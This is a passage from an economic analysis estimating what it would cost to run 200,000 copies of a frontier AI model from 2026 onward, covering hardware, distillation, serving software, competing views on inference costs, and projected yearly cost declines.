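Task-based rates, such as 5 to 10 times a year, therefore apply to the cost of the work that 200,000 copies of today's model could do, not to the cost of running 200,000 copies of a later model.

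### Where do the savings come from?

Gundlach and colleagues attributed the fall in price to better algorithms, cheaper hardware and stronger competition. Anyone can run an open model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of the chips. They therefore took the price trend for open models, divided out the fall in hardware prices, and credited the remaining threefold yearly fall to algorithms, which they define broadly enough to include smaller models and better training data. If the total price falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, hardware and competition together account for a factor of 1.7 to 3.3.

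**Hardware.** The same weights get cheaper to run on newer chips. Consider the guessed version of Mythos 5 on Nvidia's planned Rubin Ultra racks, which might be available around 2028:

- One rack might have 110 terabytes of memory. After loading the 10 terabytes of weights, it could hold 870 copies with contexts of 500,000 tokens, compared with 87 on a GB300 rack.
- Each copy's share of a decode step falls from 230 gigabytes to about 126, because ten times as many copies share the weights.
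- Each die (a single piece of silicon, of which a GB300 has two) might read memory 3.5 times as fast as a GB300 die, for about 1.5 times the mid-2026 rent.
- A million output tokens would then cost about $3.55, compared with $12.50 today.

Each copy would also write about 150 tokens a second without anyone paying extra for speed. By Steinhardt's rule, raising that to 500 would multiply the cost of output by only 1.8. The standard example would cost $23 to $33 billion a year, less than a quarter of the $124 to $143 billion it costs in 2026.

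Under these assumptions, hardware improvements alone roughly halve the cost each year. The assumptions may be optimistic, because SemiAnalysis reports that Nvidia has delayed the rack design, and Steinhardt's rule omits the fixed delays between chips, which faster memory doesn't shorten.

**Smaller models.** Distillation can let a model match a larger model's earlier scores with far fewer parameters. In spring 2026, Epoch AI rated Kimi K2.6 about as capable as GPT-5 had been in August 2025. Running the standard example on Kimi K2.6 would take 144,000 chips and cost about $4 billion a year at GB300 rents, a small fraction of the cost for Mythos 5. This estimate assumes contexts of only about 8,500 tokens, which is too short for most research agents.

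**Serving software.** The best speculative decoding triples decode speed, but Epoch AI puts the gain in a system's total throughput at only 1.6 to 2 times, because it doesn't speed up prefill. The 2026 bill is already based on three tokens per step, so a state can't count this saving again. It could still compress the KV cache further. Shrinking the cache tenfold would cut the bill to between $18 billion and $36 billion, if the model stayed as good.

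Competition may push providers to cut their margins, which would lower the price for a state that buys tokens but wouldn't help a developer that runs its own copies. If serving takes 15% of revenue, as in Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026, the price can fall by a factor of 6.7 before the provider loses money on each token.

### Does the best model keep getting more expensive?

Ord argues that each gain in ability costs more to use. Using METR's software tasks, he divided the cost of running an agent on a task by the time a person would need for it. GPT-5 costs about $13 an hour on tasks that take a person 45 minutes, but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. OpenAI's o3 costs $350 an hour on the longest tasks it can manage, which take a person an hour and a half, and it fails at half of these. The $350 is more than twice the hourly rate METR assumes for an engineer.

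Ord traces the problem to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes. He thinks this mainly teaches the model to use longer outputs well, so its owner pays for those longer outputs every time the model runs. In OpenAI's charts for o1, a 100-fold increase in computing per answer raised the model's score on a mathematics test from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in computing for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Ord estimated from these charts that reinforcement learning needs 10,000 times as much computing to match the gain from 100 times as much computing per answer.

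Epoch AI agrees that the newest abilities can be expensive at first, but expects the expense to be temporary. If building the web interface for a complex economic model costs $50,000 with the first AI able to do it, a tenfold yearly fall in price would bring the cost down to $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. Ord's data couldn't show this decline because he looked only at models that were among the best when they came out.

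Epoch AI also doubts the factor of 10,000. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its charts, and Ord had to estimate slopes from a few points. In a separate study of smaller training runs, a better reinforcement learning method gave more than twice the slope of an older one. Developers have probably improved their methods since o1.

Redwood Research challenges Ord's claim that costs are rising relative to the work done. It estimates that current frontier models cost roughly 3% as much as a person on tasks they complete half the time, and that this share has not increased as models have improved. Its *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* attributes the growing bills to the larger tasks that more capable models can do. A day's work takes a model more tokens than ten minutes' work, just as it takes a person more time.

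Three percent of $144 an hour is about $4, far below Ord's $120 or $350. The difference may come from measuring at different points on the curve. Ord's highest figures are for models at the limit of their ability, where a lot of extra spending lets them complete only slightly longer tasks. Grok 4, for example, costs $13 an hour at that point but only $0.40 at its most economical.

Costs have also risen on benchmarks whose tasks stay the same, so larger tasks don't fully explain the increase. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running the best model on a fixed benchmark rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, about half of the progress was associated with higher spending. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 on one set of reasoning puzzles.

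Both sides can be right about the trend they measured, because the best model can cost more each year while last year's ability gets cheaper. Only part of Ord's argument affects the cost of the standard example of 200,000 copies. If a new model writes more tokens per task, the copies cost the same to run but complete fewer tasks. The cost rises only if each token costs more, usually because the model is larger or the contexts are longer.

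List prices don't clearly show that running frontier models is getting cheaper so far. Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for Claude 3 Opus and Claude Opus 4, then $25 for Opus 4.5. The price of its best model rose to $50 with Mythos 5 and fell to $40 with Mythos 5.2. But prices include margins, so serving costs can rise for years without prices rising.

### What much larger models might cost

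If developers keep matching the size of their largest models to the training compute and memory they have, those models could reach 240 trillion parameters in 2028 and 1,400 trillion in 2031. The table extends the Mythos 5 estimate to these sizes, with contexts still averaging 500,000 tokens. It assumes Rubin Ultra racks for 2028 and racks from the next Nvidia generation, Feynman, for 2031. The yearly bills use the same mix of input and output as before.

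| | 2026 (Mythos 5, guessed) | 2028 | 2031 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters | 10 trillion | 240 trillion | 1,400 trillion |
| Active parameters | 1.3 trillion | 7.9 trillion | 48 trillion |
| Serving cost, million input tokens | $0.79 | $2.50 | $12.30 |
| Serving cost, million output tokens | $12.50 | $46 | $67 |
| Standard example's text at ordinary speed, per year | $46–64 billion | $164–222 billion | $306–591 billion |
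| Standard example, if speed triples the cost of output | $124–143 billion | $454–512 billion | $729 billion–$1.0 trillion |

The 2031 model has 37 times as many active parameters as the 2026 one, yet its output costs only about five times as much. Faster chips explain part of this. The rest comes from the KV cache, which as a rule of thumb grows with the square root of the active parameters and so is only six times as large per token. Input doesn't benefit from this slower growth, because the arithmetic for each token grows in direct proportion to the active parameters. By 2031, input could cost more than output for agents that reuse little of their context.

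The 2028 model loses some of the benefit of better chips because its weights don't fit in one rack. The operator has to spread them over four, and each token passes through the racks in turn. Each copy's share of the weights is then almost five times as large as its own cache. By this calculation, copies of the 2028 model would write about 40 tokens a second, and copies of the 2031 model about 50. Both are slower than the model guessed for today, which would write 60, so it is probably too optimistic to assume that speed only triples their cost.

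Customers might notice little of this. At a gross margin of 70%, the 2028 model would sell for about $14 per million input tokens and $70 per million output tokens, only 1.4 times the price of Mythos 5. The 2031 model would sell for $30 and $150. Its developer could also offer contexts of up to three million tokens, but that would raise the serving cost of output from $67 to about $200.

These figures depend on a guess about future model sizes as well as a guess about Mythos 5, so they are much less certain than the 2026 bill. A developer could also decide that a smaller model was good enough, though so far there is still a reason to want better ones. Epoch AI's *Publications* lists a November 2026 test of six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on Epoch's own work. None of them met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

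### What pushed costs up in 2026

The long-term rent for a GB300 rose by 20% in about half a year, to $3.96 an hour in mid-2026, even though hardware normally loses value as it ages. At that rent, the standard example would cost $149 billion to $171 billion a year. A six-year contract cost about $4.00 an hour, slightly more than a three-year one, which suggests that the companies signing for six years didn't expect rents to drop soon.

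The rise is consistent with fast-growing demand for tokens and slower-growing supply. Epoch AI expected everyday users to move to smaller models as large ones became more expensive to use. Anthropic had already reduced its customers' quotas at busy times, and SpaceX could resell computing at well above the usual contract rate.

Epoch AI estimates that high-bandwidth memory made up 63% of the component costs of AI chips in 2026, up from 52% in early 2024. A buyer running 200,000 copies with long contexts can't easily save money by choosing chips with less memory, because reading memory takes up most of the time in decode.

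Some prices have fallen despite the shortage of computing, as when Anthropic cut its list prices in September 2026 while it was still short. But a state that ordered enough computing for the standard example would make the shortage much worse. It would be trying to rent more than half of the world's March 2026 capacity, and no provider would keep charging $3.30 an hour.

### The standard example in later years

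The table starts from an assumed bill of $130 billion at the end of 2026, a round figure within the $124 to $143 billion range, and applies a constant yearly fall to it. The figures are for a model that stays as capable as Mythos 5 and does the same amount of work.

| Fall per year | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | End of 2029 | End of 2031 | Reaches $10 billion | Reaches $1 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
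| None | $130 billion | $130 billion | $130 billion | $130 billion | never | never |
| 3 times | $43 billion | $14 billion | $4.8 billion | $535 million | 2029 | 2031 |
| 10 times | $13 billion | $1.3 billion | $130 million | $1.3 million | 2028 | 2029 |
| 50 times | $2.6 billion | $52 million | $1 million | $416 | 2027 | 2028 |

At Zhu's rate of 40% a year, the bill would reach $10 billion around the start of 2032 and $1 billion in 2036.

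The dates are not very sensitive to the starting figure. If the 2026 bill were ten times higher, each date would be about two years later if costs fall threefold a year, one year later if they fall tenfold, and seven months later if they fall 50-fold. The table is therefore still useful to readers who doubt the guess about Mythos 5 but accept one of the rates.

No rate in the table can safely be extended for long. The $416 in the bottom row makes this obvious for the fastest rate. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of achieving the highest scores on GPQA Diamond fell by a factor of 31 a year, while the price of achieving the lowest scores fell by a factor of only 1.7. Prices seem to fall fastest for new abilities that no small model has yet. If so, a rate measured on this year's best model would slow as that model aged.

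There is also a limit to how small a model can get. Epoch AI thinks that below some number of parameters, a model can't be a good general agent however its developer trains it. It adds that models trained heavily on the outputs of larger ones tend to be more brittle and to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere. Many software efficiency gains can be made only once. For example, storing a model's weights in four bits instead of eight halves the memory they need, but developers can't keep halving it for many more years.

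Electricity and upkeep also limit how far the cost can fall. Epoch AI puts the operating expenses of a one-gigawatt data centre at $0.9 billion a year, less than half the figure assumed in the earlier estimate for a state buying its own chips. The standard example needs 9.6 to 11 gigawatts on today's hardware, so running it would cost $9 to $10 billion a year even if the chips and buildings were free. Cheaper chips could bring the total down to about $10 billion a year, but reaching $1 billion would also require using much less power for each piece of work.

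A decline in cost that slows over time may be more realistic than any row of the table. If the cost fell tenfold in 2027, threefold in 2028 and 1.7-fold in each year after that, it would fall below $10 billion in 2028 and below $1 billion in 2031. These rates are only illustrative, and a chip shortage could delay the first large fall by a year or more.
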